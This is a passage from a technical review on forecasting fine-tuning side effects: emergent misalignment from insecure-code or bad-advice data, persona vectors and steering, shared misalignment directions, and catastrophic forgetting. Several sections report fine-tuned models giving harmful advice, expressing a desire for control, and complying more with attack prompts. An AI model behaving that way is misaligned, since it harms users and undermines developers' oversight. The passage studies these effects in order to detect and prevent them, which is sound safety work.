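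The distance measure also matters. For Gemma 3 fine-tuned on insecure code, using Euclidean distance reversed the sign of the correlation because it mostly reflected the lengths of the vectors, which the cosine ignores.

For the three advice datasets, distance may also reflect how open-ended a prompt is. Open-ended prompts, such as a request for a recommendation, were closer to those datasets, and they also give a model more room to say something evil. Insecure code showed no such pattern, but distance was still predictive, with an average correlation of −0.75 for four models trained on insecure code, measured on all 2,000 prompts without the filter.

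A more basic limit is that these distances don't depend on the training answers. If one dataset gave good medical advice and another gave bad advice in answer to the same questions, both would have the same center, and each test prompt's distance from the center would be the same for both. The method can therefore suggest where misalignment will appear if a dataset causes it, but not whether the dataset will cause it.

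Distance also fails to predict how small changes in wording affect the scores. Li and colleagues took eight standard test questions and made 200 versions of each by adding random tokens at the end. The added tokens hardly changed the meaning, but the versions' evilness scores spread over 50 points or more. Across three models and two kinds of rewording, the correlation between distance and evilness score ranged from −0.23 to +0.07. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on the 822 prompts did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75, but fitting it requires a fine-tuned model.

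Other experiments support the idea that misalignment is stronger near the training data. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the prompt included a code template or a note about Python programming. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment stayed substantial when the topic changed but the task stayed the same, and fell sharply when the task changed, even if the topics were similar. A developer with a dataset of bad cooking advice should therefore test the model's advice on other subjects before testing other tasks, such as translating recipes.

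### Learning from a sample of scored prompts

A single distance discards most of the information in a representation. Zhang and colleagues instead used a regression to find the useful parts. They recorded the representation of each test prompt before fine-tuning, measured its component along each of 150 random directions, and squared the results. They then fitted a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets many weights to zero, to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be on a scale from 0 to 100.

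The table shows results on held-out questions, using the last prompt token. Errors are root mean squared errors, and the baseline always predicts the average score.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Test questions | Variance explained | Error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, financial advice | 1,414 general questions | 39% | 20.6 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, financial advice | 320 questions about harm | 49% | 17.1 | 24.1 |
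| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, insecure code | 320 questions about harm | 38% | 18.6 | 24.0 |

Across all versions of the test, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variance between individual questions, without averaging them in bins. Explaining 39% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62, which is strong for single prompts. But an error of around 20 points is still large when a developer wants to know whether one answer will be harmful.

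The regression was fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it cannot forecast anything before fine-tuning. It could help a developer who has done a trial run and scored a few hundred answers choose which of many thousands of untested prompts to check next. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a regression fitted to one dataset works for another. They point out that the training data must matter too, since otherwise every harmful dataset would produce nearly the same scores on the same questions.

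Another experiment helps explain why distance predicts side effects. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each test prompt's representation lay in the space spanned by the 128 main directions of the training prompts. The greater this overlap before fine-tuning, the more similar the direction in which the test prompt's representation later moved was to that of the training prompts. At layer 32, a curve based on the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for a curve based on random directions. At the last layer, the overlap explained only 26%.

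### Persona vectors

When a developer has a specific trait in mind, such as sycophancy, the training answers can be compared with a direction for that trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* for this purpose in 2025. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one:

1. Write instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it. For "evil", one tells the model to harm and manipulate people, and the other tells it to be harmless.
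2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use 20 questions and five phrasings of the instructions.
3. Have a judge model score the answers, and keep only those that are coherent and show the intended behavior.
4. Average the representations over the tokens of the answers in each group, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \bar a_{\text{trait}} - \bar a_{\text{opposite}}.$$

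To check that the direction affects behavior, the researchers *steer* the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations as it generates text, then see whether the trait becomes stronger.

For a forecast, the developer runs the base model on the planned training data and measures how far the answers point along $v$. The topic alone can affect this number, since a question about poison might score high on "evil" even with a sensible answer. The *projection difference* corrects for this by comparing each training answer $y_i$ with the answer $y_i'$ that the base model would have written to the same prompt:

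$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}\cdot\left[a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i')\right].$$

Suppose the trait direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1. If a training answer has the representation $(2, 1)$ and the base model's own answer has $(1, 0.5)$, their projections onto this direction are 2 and 1, and the difference is 1. If the average difference across a dataset is large and positive, fine-tuning on it should push the model toward the trait. Unlike distance from the training prompts, this score depends on the answers, so it can separate good medical advice from bad.

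The formula does not convert the difference into percentage points of evil behavior. A developer has to estimate that conversion from earlier fine-tunes, or use the score only to rank datasets by risk. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) cites Chen's work as evidence that shifts toward a persona direction can predict changes in behavior, though its own method predicts bad behavior in one subject area from its rate in another. Projecting the proposed data gives a forecast before training, while a shift in the fine-tuned model's activations can only give an early warning during or after training.

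The vector filter in Kowal's experiments, which is closely related to this method, had trouble with mistaken math solutions. The projection difference might do better because it removes the effect of the math questions, but a wrong calculation may still look nothing like evil in the base model's representations. The method also covers only the traits for which the developer has made vectors.

A developer may be able to reuse a vector extracted earlier in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from OLMo 3 7B at many points in its pretraining. The first usable ones appeared within the first 0.22% of the run, and vectors from early pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same trait at the end of pretraining, so two directions can have similar effects on behavior without being close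 to parallel.

### Adding the data's average to the base model

Wang and colleagues, who named the forecasting task Data2Behavior, propose a method that does not require a list of trait vectors. Their idea is to imitate the effect of training by adding a summary of the data to the base model's activations:

1. Run the base model on each training example and record the representation of the last token at every layer.
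2. Average the vectors at each layer $l$ to get the data's signature, $h^{(l)}$.
3. While the base model answers a test question, replace its activations $a^{(l)}$ with $a^{(l)} + \alpha h^{(l)}$. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength.
4. Sample ten answers to each question and count how often the unwanted behavior appears. That rate is the forecast.

The method took 449 seconds of GPU time for the panda dataset on Qwen3-14B, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model named the favored animal, person or place.

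| Model and target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, panda | 1.6% | 23.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, New York City | 15.2% | 38.6% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, panda | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
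| Gemma 3 12B, New York City | 2.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom on Qwen3-14B were close. For Reagan, the method correctly predicted an increase, but of 12.6 points instead of 89. For New York City on the same model, it predicted an increase, but the rate fell sharply. Over all eight cases, the forecasts were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 31 for predicting no change. The method got the direction right in six cases, but always predicting an increase would have been right in seven.

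Wang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ after seeing the results, which makes even this record hard to interpret. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result for each case. In their appendix, they describe the rule as choosing the $\alpha$ that brings out the behavior most while the answers still make sense. A developer could apply that rule before training, but it can never predict that a behavior will become less common, because the range includes $\alpha = 0$, where the forecast equals the base model's own rate. It therefore could not have predicted the fall in answers naming New York City.

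With a signature computed from 32 examples, the predicted rate for Reagan was 18.8% at $\alpha = 1$, 21.4% at $\alpha = 2$ and 3.2% at $\alpha = 3$, where the text began to break down. All three are far below 98.4%. With only four examples, the forecast at $\alpha = 1$ was 15.6%, so the method needs very little data to detect the direction. However, every example in these datasets carried the hidden preference. Mixing in ordinary data would weaken the signature, and the researchers left that case for later work.

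Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would comply with attack prompts, which it did 40.75% of the time before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that mention safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions that do not mention safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

All four forecasts were in the right direction, but their average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 points for predicting no change. The method also ranked both instruction datasets as more dangerous than both code datasets, when the reverse was true. For the instructions that mention safety, *subtracting* twice the signature raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, about as much as adding it did. At least in that case, the increase may come from disturbing the model rather than from anything specific in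 the data.

A fairer test would choose $\alpha$ on some datasets and score the forecasts on others. It would also compare each forecast with one for ordinary data. Fine-tuning on ordinary data lowered the share of answers naming New York City even more than fine-tuning on data favoring the city did. Relative to that control, the data favoring the city had a small effect in the expected direction. The method missed the much larger effect of fine-tuning itself.

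### Is there a shared misalignment direction?

If the same internal direction mediates all emergent misalignment, a developer could find it once and check every new dataset against it. But if the direction depends on the dataset, a check built from one kind of harmful data could miss other kinds.

In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had very similar directions for misalignment, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. They computed each direction by subtracting the model's average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. Li and colleagues object that the datasets were themselves similar, because all of them consisted of people asking for advice and getting bad answers.

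To test the effect of format, they rewrote advice as code and code as advice while trying to keep the content the same. For example, a false claim that taking supplements disqualifies someone from donating blood became a function that returns the wrong eligibility. The misalignment rate was lower for the code version in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. The rewriting may also have made the harm less obvious, since a wrong line in a function isn't addressed to a patient as bad advice is. Presentation therefore matters, but the drop may not be due to format alone.

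They then compared the misalignment directions from different fine-tunes of the same model. The cosines below are averages over layers.

| Model | Fine-tuning datasets | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
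| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

A low cosine does not rule out a shared effect, as the early persona vectors show, so an intervention is a better test. The OLMo model fine-tuned on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%, so a safeguard based on the wrong dataset would have made this model worse.

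Li and colleagues also argue against the popular explanation that fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona. They told four base models to be evil and measured the distance from the insecure-code data again. The correlation between this distance and evilness averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models. But it varied widely between models, with +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for OLMo, whose fine-tuned version had almost the same correlation. The result counts against a persona that is equally strong on every prompt, but fine-tuning might still strengthen a persona mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

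The best evidence that bad code and bad advice activate a shared persona comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad code and on bad advice in eight subjects, then looked for features that had become more active. To find them, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Its increase perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, including those trained on code. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

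The same experiments also provide evidence for Li's view. The code model had the most unusual pattern of active features, and it also misbehaved differently. It more often mentioned a desire for control, while the advice models more often gave users harmful advice. Domingues and colleagues likewise found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways.

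The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, although measured misalignment was still 0%. Misalignment became measurable at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code. The researchers measured the feature after fine-tuning, so this was not a forecast from the training data. The result suggests that developers should check such features in a small trial, because misalignment may not show up in ordinary tests at that stage.

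Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the shared structure before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in content and format could not affect the comparison. For each of four subjects, including code, Nadaf kept the four main directions in which the model's internal representations differed. The sets of directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets would score less than 0.001.

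Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the base model without fine-tuning raised its misalignment rate to as much as 45.4%. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior in the training data, so the removal may have blocked the ability to play any bad character rather than one particular route to misalignment. All these results come from a single model.

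Nadaf also used gradients from the first training step to forecast the shift toward misaligned answers. Across prompts, the estimated shift had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shift after up to 375 steps. But the estimated shift was larger for ordinary chat data than for insecure code. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the same code with an educational purpose. As with distance, the forecast was better at identifying which prompts would change than which datasets would do harm.

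Evidence from advice data alone cannot settle the dispute. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked its attention heads, the small units that move information between tokens, by how much each contributed to the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Restoring the top five to their original outputs lowered the misalignment rate from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one. This is good evidence that advice datasets share a mechanism, but Li and colleagues had also found high cosines among advice datasets.

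The two sides may be measuring different parts of the same change. Fine-tuning on harmful data could strengthen a shared persona and also change things specific to the dataset, such as how the model uses code. Subtracting aligned answers from misaligned ones would then give a mixture of both. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* reports a result that fits this account. The main direction for toxic text closely matched the second most important direction for insecure code, not the first. A stronger test would remove Nadaf's persona directions while fine-tuning several models on code alone.

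Until then, a developer who checks new data against a misalignment direction should build the direction from examples in the same format as the data. A low score on a direction built from medical advice examples would be weak evidence that a coding dataset is safe.

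## When learning a new task damages an old one

Theories of interference are meant to explain which old skills will get worse when a model learns a new task. They start from models simple enough to solve exactly.

### Two tasks with one example each

Take a linear model, which multiplies each entry of its input by a weight and adds up the results. The old task has a single example with the input $x_1$, and the new task has a single example with the input $x_2$. Both inputs have length 1, and they meet at an angle $t$. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analyze models of this kind on the assumption that one set of weights, $w^*$, would answer both tasks correctly. Choose the axes so that

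$$x_1 = (1, 0), \qquad x_2 = (\cos t, \sin t), \qquad w^* = (a, b).$$

The correct answers are then $a$ for the old example and $a\cos t + b\sin t$ for the new one. Training goes as follows:

1. The model starts with both weights at zero and trains on the old example. Gradient descent can move the weights only along the input, so it stops at $(a, 0)$. The old answer is now exactly right, but the model has learned nothing about $b$.
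2. On the new example the model outputs $a\cos t$, which falls short by $b\sin t$.
3. Training on the new example moves the weights along $x_2$ until the shortfall is gone. They end at $(a, 0) + b\sin t\,(\cos t, \sin t)$.
4. The model's output for the old example is now $a + b\sin t\cos t$ instead of $a$.

The squared error on the old task is therefore

$$b^2 \sin^2 t\,\cos^2 t.$$

With $b = 1$ it takes these values:

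| Angle between the inputs | 0° | 10° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 80° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the old task | 0 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 |

The sine measures how much the model still has to learn, and the cosine measures how much of the correction spills over onto the old example. Identical inputs leave nothing to learn, and perpendicular inputs allow no spillover. The damage is greatest halfway between. (The two-weight network from the start of this report had an angle of 45° and $b = 2$, which gives the error of 1 found there.)

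A forecaster therefore cannot tell from similarity alone whether the damage will increase or decrease. As the angle between the new task and the old one shrinks, the tasks become more similar, but the damage increases from 80° to 45° and then decreases from 45° to 10°.

When tasks have many examples, the inputs of each task span a space of directions, and a set of *principal angles* describes how the two spaces lie relative to each other. Evron and colleagues prove that the new task does no damage, whatever the correct answers are, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. Two tasks can therefore share some directions completely without interfering, as long as their remaining directions are perpendicular.

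### Repeated tasks and long chains

If the developer alternates between the two tasks, the most harmful angle between them shrinks with each round. After $n$ rounds of training on the old task and then the new one, the worst-case error on the old task is $(\cos^2 t)^{2n-1}\sin^2 t$, where $t$ is the angle. After ten rounds, the worst angle is about 13°, with an error of 0.02, and the error at 45° is almost zero. Repetition therefore repairs the damage faster when the tasks are moderately different than when they are very similar.

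Training on a long sequence of different tasks can do far more harm to an old task than any single step would do alone. Suppose a model learns the old example and then nine others, each at 10° to the one before, so that the last is perpendicular to the old one. With the worst-case $w^*$, the squared error on the old example ends at 0.76, whereas training on the last example straight after the old one would have done no damage. Evron and colleagues prove that with enough tasks in a bad order, the average error on all the tasks seen so far can come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. A developer who fine-tunes a model repeatedly should therefore compare each new version with the original as well as the previous version.

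### Overlap and remaining error

Large networks are not linear, but for small weight changes they behave almost as if they were, with the gradient of each output taking the place of the input. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, use this approximation to write the damage as a product. One factor is the overlap between the gradients of the old and new tasks. Another is the error that the model still makes on the new task before it trains on it. (The formula also gives more weight to directions in which the old data vary a lot.)

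Doan and colleagues concluded that more closely aligned tasks cause more forgetting, which contradicts the table above. They based this on an upper bound on the damage that treats the remaining error as a separate quantity. In the one-example case, the overlap contributes $\cos^2 t$, which grows as the tasks align, but the remaining error contributes $b^2\sin^2 t$, which shrinks. Evron and colleagues point out that this makes the bound loose.

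The remaining error does not always shrink, however. Let the correct answers be $y_1$ and $y_2$. The shortfall in step 2 is then $y_2 - y_1\cos t$, and the squared error on the old task is

$$(y_2 - y_1\cos t)^2\cos^2 t.$$

If the old answer is 1 and the new one is −1, this rises from zero at 90° to 1.46 at 45° and 4 at 0°. Evron and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting the length of $w^*$, since weights that give opposite answers to nearly identical inputs have to be very large. Real fine-tunes do include such cases. For example, training a model to comply with requests it used to refuse gives familiar prompts opposite answers. Doan's conclusion is the better guide in those cases.

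A forecaster needs to know both how wrong the base model is on the new data and how much the tasks overlap. A first-order estimate already combines the two, because each training example's gradient grows with the model's error on that example.

### Similarity as the network represents it

The angle in these formulas is between gradients or internal features, and it may not match a person's idea of which tasks are similar. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports such a mismatch in image networks. After a network had learned to tell apart two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, training it on another pair of objects did less damage than training it on a pair of animals. But when the first task had included two animals and two objects, the result was reversed, and training on new objects harmed the old object categories more than the old animal categories.

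They argue that a network trained only on ships and trucks hasn't learned to represent animals differently from objects. It represents all the new categories as fairly similar to the old ones, and the slightly less similar ones fall in the harmful middle range. A network trained on both animals and objects represents the two more distinctly. To test this explanation, the researchers added a third category of assorted other images to the original two-category task, so that the network would learn to separate unfamiliar images from the original categories. Later tasks could then do less damage. Because the same new dataset can harm one base model but not another, a forecaster should measure similarity in the model that will be trained.

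Ramasesh and colleagues also looked for where in the network the damage occurred. The layers near the input hardly changed during training on the new task, and freezing the lowest of them barely affected how well the network learned it. After this training, they reset blocks of layers to their values from before it. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much of the accuracy on the old task, far more than resetting those nearest the input did.

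In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) trained a small "student" network to imitate one fixed "teacher" network and then another. They distinguished similarity between the teachers' input weights, measured by cosine, from similarity between their output weights. The student keeps a separate set of output weights for each task, so only changes to its shared input weights can cause forgetting. As in the linear case, teachers with intermediate similarity between their input weights caused the most forgetting.

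In wider networks, the researchers also varied the similarity of the teachers' output weights. Peak damage during training was lowest when the teachers used unrelated features but identical output weights, while damage at the end was lowest when both the features and the output weights were identical. Very similar tasks could cause a large error that later training corrected. A forecast based on a short trial may therefore overestimate lasting damage, because the trial may end when the skill is at its worst, before further training repairs it.

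### Spare capacity

Model size changes the curve as well. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, start with an arbitrary old task in a linear model and create the new task by randomly rotating the old inputs within some share $\alpha$ of the model's dimensions. A larger $\alpha$ makes the tasks less similar. They derive the worst-case damage, averaged over rotations, for any amount of spare capacity. The formula simplifies at the two extremes:

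| Share of dimensions rotated | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data fill almost none of the dimensions: $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$ | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Old data fill all the dimensions: $2\alpha$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

A model with plenty of spare capacity again suffers the most damage when the tasks are of intermediate similarity. If the model has no spare capacity, the damage grows steadily as the tasks become less similar, because the old data already determine every weight and learning anything different means overwriting those weights.

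A completely unrelated task is safe for a model with a lot of unused space and dangerous for one without it. This is because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, which is harmless. In a plane, they meet at 45° on average, which is the most harmful angle in the two-example case.

Goldfarb and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern in real networks. They trained networks on handwritten digits and then on the same digits with a central square of pixels scrambled. In a network with 400 units per layer, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide in a 28-pixel-wide image. In a network with 20 units per layer, scrambling a medium-sized square caused about as much forgetting as scrambling the whole image.

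### What carried over to language models

These network experiments used small image classifiers and synthetic tasks. Later work on language models also suggests that spare capacity matters. *Forgetting in Language Models* pretrained models of several sizes to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish, and the larger models forgot less. Among models with 6 million parameters, those pretrained for longer forgot more. A model of that size trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not learn Spanish without losing English, but one trained on 20 tokens per parameter could, as long as the training also penalized changes in its predictions on text it had generated itself.

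That penalty mattered more than size. Text sampled from the model before fine-tuning worked about as well as real pretraining data and nearly eliminated forgetting when the model had spare capacity. A forecast therefore has to specify whether the recipe includes such replay, as well as the model's capacity. Lower learning rates also reduced forgetting, with diminishing returns, but at low rates, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed to learn the new data.

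Whether forgetting happens near the output depends on the training data. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze one group of weights at a time while training language models on Korean text. Much of the damage came from the output embeddings, the vectors a model uses to score each possible next token. Freezing the output weights that received the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31–51% in five of six models, without slowing the learning of Korean. Freezing an equal number of weights in the middle layers reduced it by at most 12%. With English instruction data, however, freezing all the output embeddings reduced forgetting by less than 3% in two Pythia models. Freezing the feed-forward layers reduced it by 28% and 40%, but also hindered learning somewhat.

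The damage from Korean occurs because every training step slightly lowers the score of any token that never appears as the correct answer. These updates would stay small under plain gradient descent, but because they all point in the same direction, Adam rescales them into full-sized steps.

Han and colleagues rank datasets before training by the share of correct next tokens in a sample of old text that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. Each cell of the table gives this share, followed by the measured rise in loss per token on old text.

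| Base model | Math data | Code data | Korean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 34%, 0.043 | 56%, 0.080 | 63%, 0.657 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 34%, 0.056 | 56%, 0.083 | 63%, 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51%, 0.026 | 53%, 0.181 | 61%, 0.626 |

The count ranks the datasets correctly for every model, without gradients or a trial run. But there are only three datasets, and their order is the same in all three models, so the models are not three independent tests. The count is also a poor guide to the size of the damage. In Qwen, math and code differ by two percentage points in the count but by a factor of seven in the damage. Across different base models, the rank correlation was only 0.60.

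Neither of these language-model studies varied the similarity of the tasks in small steps, so neither tests whether intermediate similarity is worst.

### Divergence from the base model

Another approach ignores similarity and asks how far fine-tuning has moved the model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts $x$ from the new task:

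$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if both models give every answer $y$ the same probability. Suppose a question has two equally correct answers and the base model gives each a probability of 0.5. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51, although the model is just as accurate as before.

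Shenfeld and colleagues tried to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The model therefore tends to settle on correct answers that the base model was already reasonably likely to produce. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce whatever answers are in the dataset, even if the base model was very unlikely to produce them.

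To test the idea thoroughly, they built a toy problem from images of digits and clothing. A small network first learned both, then trained further on the digits alone, where it only had to say whether a digit was odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so there were many equally good solutions. The researchers trained with several methods and many learning rates, collecting about 500 models and checkpoints per method, and measured how much the network forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variance in forgetting. Other measures did worse:

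| Measure of change in the toy problem | Variance in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, as defined above | 96% |
| KL divergence with the models' roles reversed | 93% |
| Total variation distance between the outputs | 80% |
| Size of the weight change (three versions) | 34–58% |
| Size of the change in activations (two versions) | 52–55% |

More training tends to increase both divergence and forgetting, which could by itself explain why the two are correlated. Another experiment gives stronger evidence that divergence matters. The researchers calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting models forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning.

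The fit was weaker in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on math, science questions and software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. A quadratic curve explained 71% of the variance, and they attribute the rest to noise in estimating the divergence and the accuracy. Both percentages measure how well a curve matches the runs it was fitted to, so a forecast for a new dataset would probably be less accurate.

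Supervised fine-tuning on the science questions gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The finding that larger models forget less came from comparing models with equal pretraining loss, whereas the larger Qwen models started out with better general skills. A developer who switches to a larger model in the same family may therefore not see less forgetting.

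### A less regular relation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting, but in their experiments divergence predicted forgetting less reliably. They trained two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, on three tasks: following instructions, general knowledge, and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. For each task they compared reinforcement learning with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on answers from a larger model and the other on the base model's own correct answers.

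Across these 18 runs, the correlation between the divergence and the average drop on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variance. The rank correlation is almost the same, at 0.54. Reinforcement learning always had the smallest divergence and the smallest drop. The two kinds of supervised fine-tuning were much harder to tell apart:

| Model and new task | Base model's own answers: divergence, drop | Larger model's answers: divergence, drop |
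|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 52, 6.9 points | 61, 26.2 points |
| Llama, knowledge | 39, 34.6 points | 48, 28.9 points |
| Llama, Countdown | 797, 25.3 points | 1,255, 24.2 points |
| Qwen, instructions | 25, 3.0 points | 48, 6.2 points |
| Qwen, knowledge | 3, 14.0 points | 9, 11.9 points |
| Qwen, Countdown | 896, 19.5 points | 847, 29.5 points |

The run with the larger divergence had the larger drop in only two of the six pairs. The scale also varies between tasks. Qwen lost 14 points after a divergence of 3 on knowledge questions, while Llama lost nothing after a divergence of 71 from reinforcement learning on Countdown. This may be partly because the divergence of a whole answer adds up over its tokens. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the irregularity may be noise.

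Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and length of training many times on the same few datasets, while Chen and colleagues mostly compared different sources of answers with fixed settings. The evidence therefore supports using divergence to choose among settings for one dataset, or to tell which training methods do less damage to old tasks. It only weakly supports using divergence to rank two supervised datasets, and a conversion from divergence to lost points that works for one task is unlikely to work for another.

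Chen and colleagues also show that training on the base model's own answers doesn't always prevent forgetting. Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own correct answers to knowledge questions. In the Qwen models, generating fresh answers from the current model at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting to little or none.

### Using divergence in a forecast

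Measuring divergence requires a fine-tuned model, so a developer needs at least a trial run. But the measurement uses only prompts from the new task, so a developer who can't list every old skill worth protecting can still measure the divergence at each checkpoint and stop training when it grows too large.

A developer can compute a rough upper limit on the reversed divergence before training. If the fine-tuned model matched the distribution of the new answers exactly, this divergence would equal the fall in average loss on those answers. That fall cannot exceed the base model's average loss on them, so a low loss rules out a large shift of this kind on the new task. A high loss is less informative, because answers can be varied and hard to predict even when the model needs to change little to match them. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this limit as a forecast.

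Divergence is also a single number for the whole model, so it cannot show which skills will get worse. One fine-tune could damage arithmetic, while another with the same divergence could damage the refusal of harmful requests. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not yet know why a large shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge. To predict which skills will get worse, a developer has to estimate the overlap with each skill separately or consult a forgetting matrix from earlier training runs.

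## Forecasting from the records of earlier training runs

Records of what earlier fine-tuning runs damaged can help forecast what the next run will damage, even if nobody knows why, as long as the pattern is regular enough to extend to that run.

### Which old answers a correction will flip

In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) studied how to forecast which old answers will become wrong when a developer corrects a single wrong answer. They used BART0 and FLAN-T5 models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters, which had already learned many tasks. For each question a model got wrong, they fine-tuned a fresh copy on that question alone, usually for 30 steps. They then tested the copy on 3,600 old examples and recorded which answers had changed from right to wrong. Depending on the setup, 1% to 10% had. The forecaster has to predict whether this change will occur for each pair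 of a corrected question and an old example.

It is often hard to see why correcting a model on one example makes it forget another. After FLAN-T5 was corrected on a question about research methods, it no longer recognized "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates. The explanation lies in the *logits*, the raw scores for possible next tokens that a model converts into probabilities.

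| Token | Logit on the corrected question, before and after | Logit on the old example, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| "Duplicates" | −6.24, −10.02 | −2.23, −2.63 |
| "Not" | −6.05, −9.43 | −2.30, −2.56 |

On the corrected question, neither token had any real chance of being chosen, so the large falls in their logits made no difference to the answer. About a tenth of each fall carried over to the old example, where the two tokens were nearly tied. "Duplicates" went from 0.07 ahead to 0.07 behind, so the answer changed.

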